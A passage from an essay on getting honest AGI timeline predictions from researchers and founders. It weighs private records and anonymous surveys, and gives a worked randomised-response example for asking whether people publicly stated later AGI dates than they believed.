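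Private records made at the time are free of hindsight and of the wish to impress the public. Toby Ord's eight curves from 2017 are the best example, but they cover one small group of colleagues, and the public has them only because Ord kept and chose to release them. People can also slant what they say in private. A founder writing a confidential letter to an investor has the same motives to do this as one writing a press release, and perhaps a stronger one.

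Anonymous surveys give people little reason to lie, but many respondents have no settled date to reveal. In his reply to Taylor, Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Their answers would measure the pressures directly and show whether more people were holding back early dates or late ones.

Survey researchers can use randomised response to question people who distrust even an anonymous form. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Suppose the question is "Have you ever given a later AGI date in public than you believed?" and 58% say yes. About 50 of those 58 points come from people who got heads. The other eight come from the half who answered honestly, so about 16% of respondents have done it, but no single "yes" proves that the person who gave it did.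 The coin adds noise, so the method needs many more respondents than a direct question. It also can't detect people who have persuaded themselves that they believed the later date.
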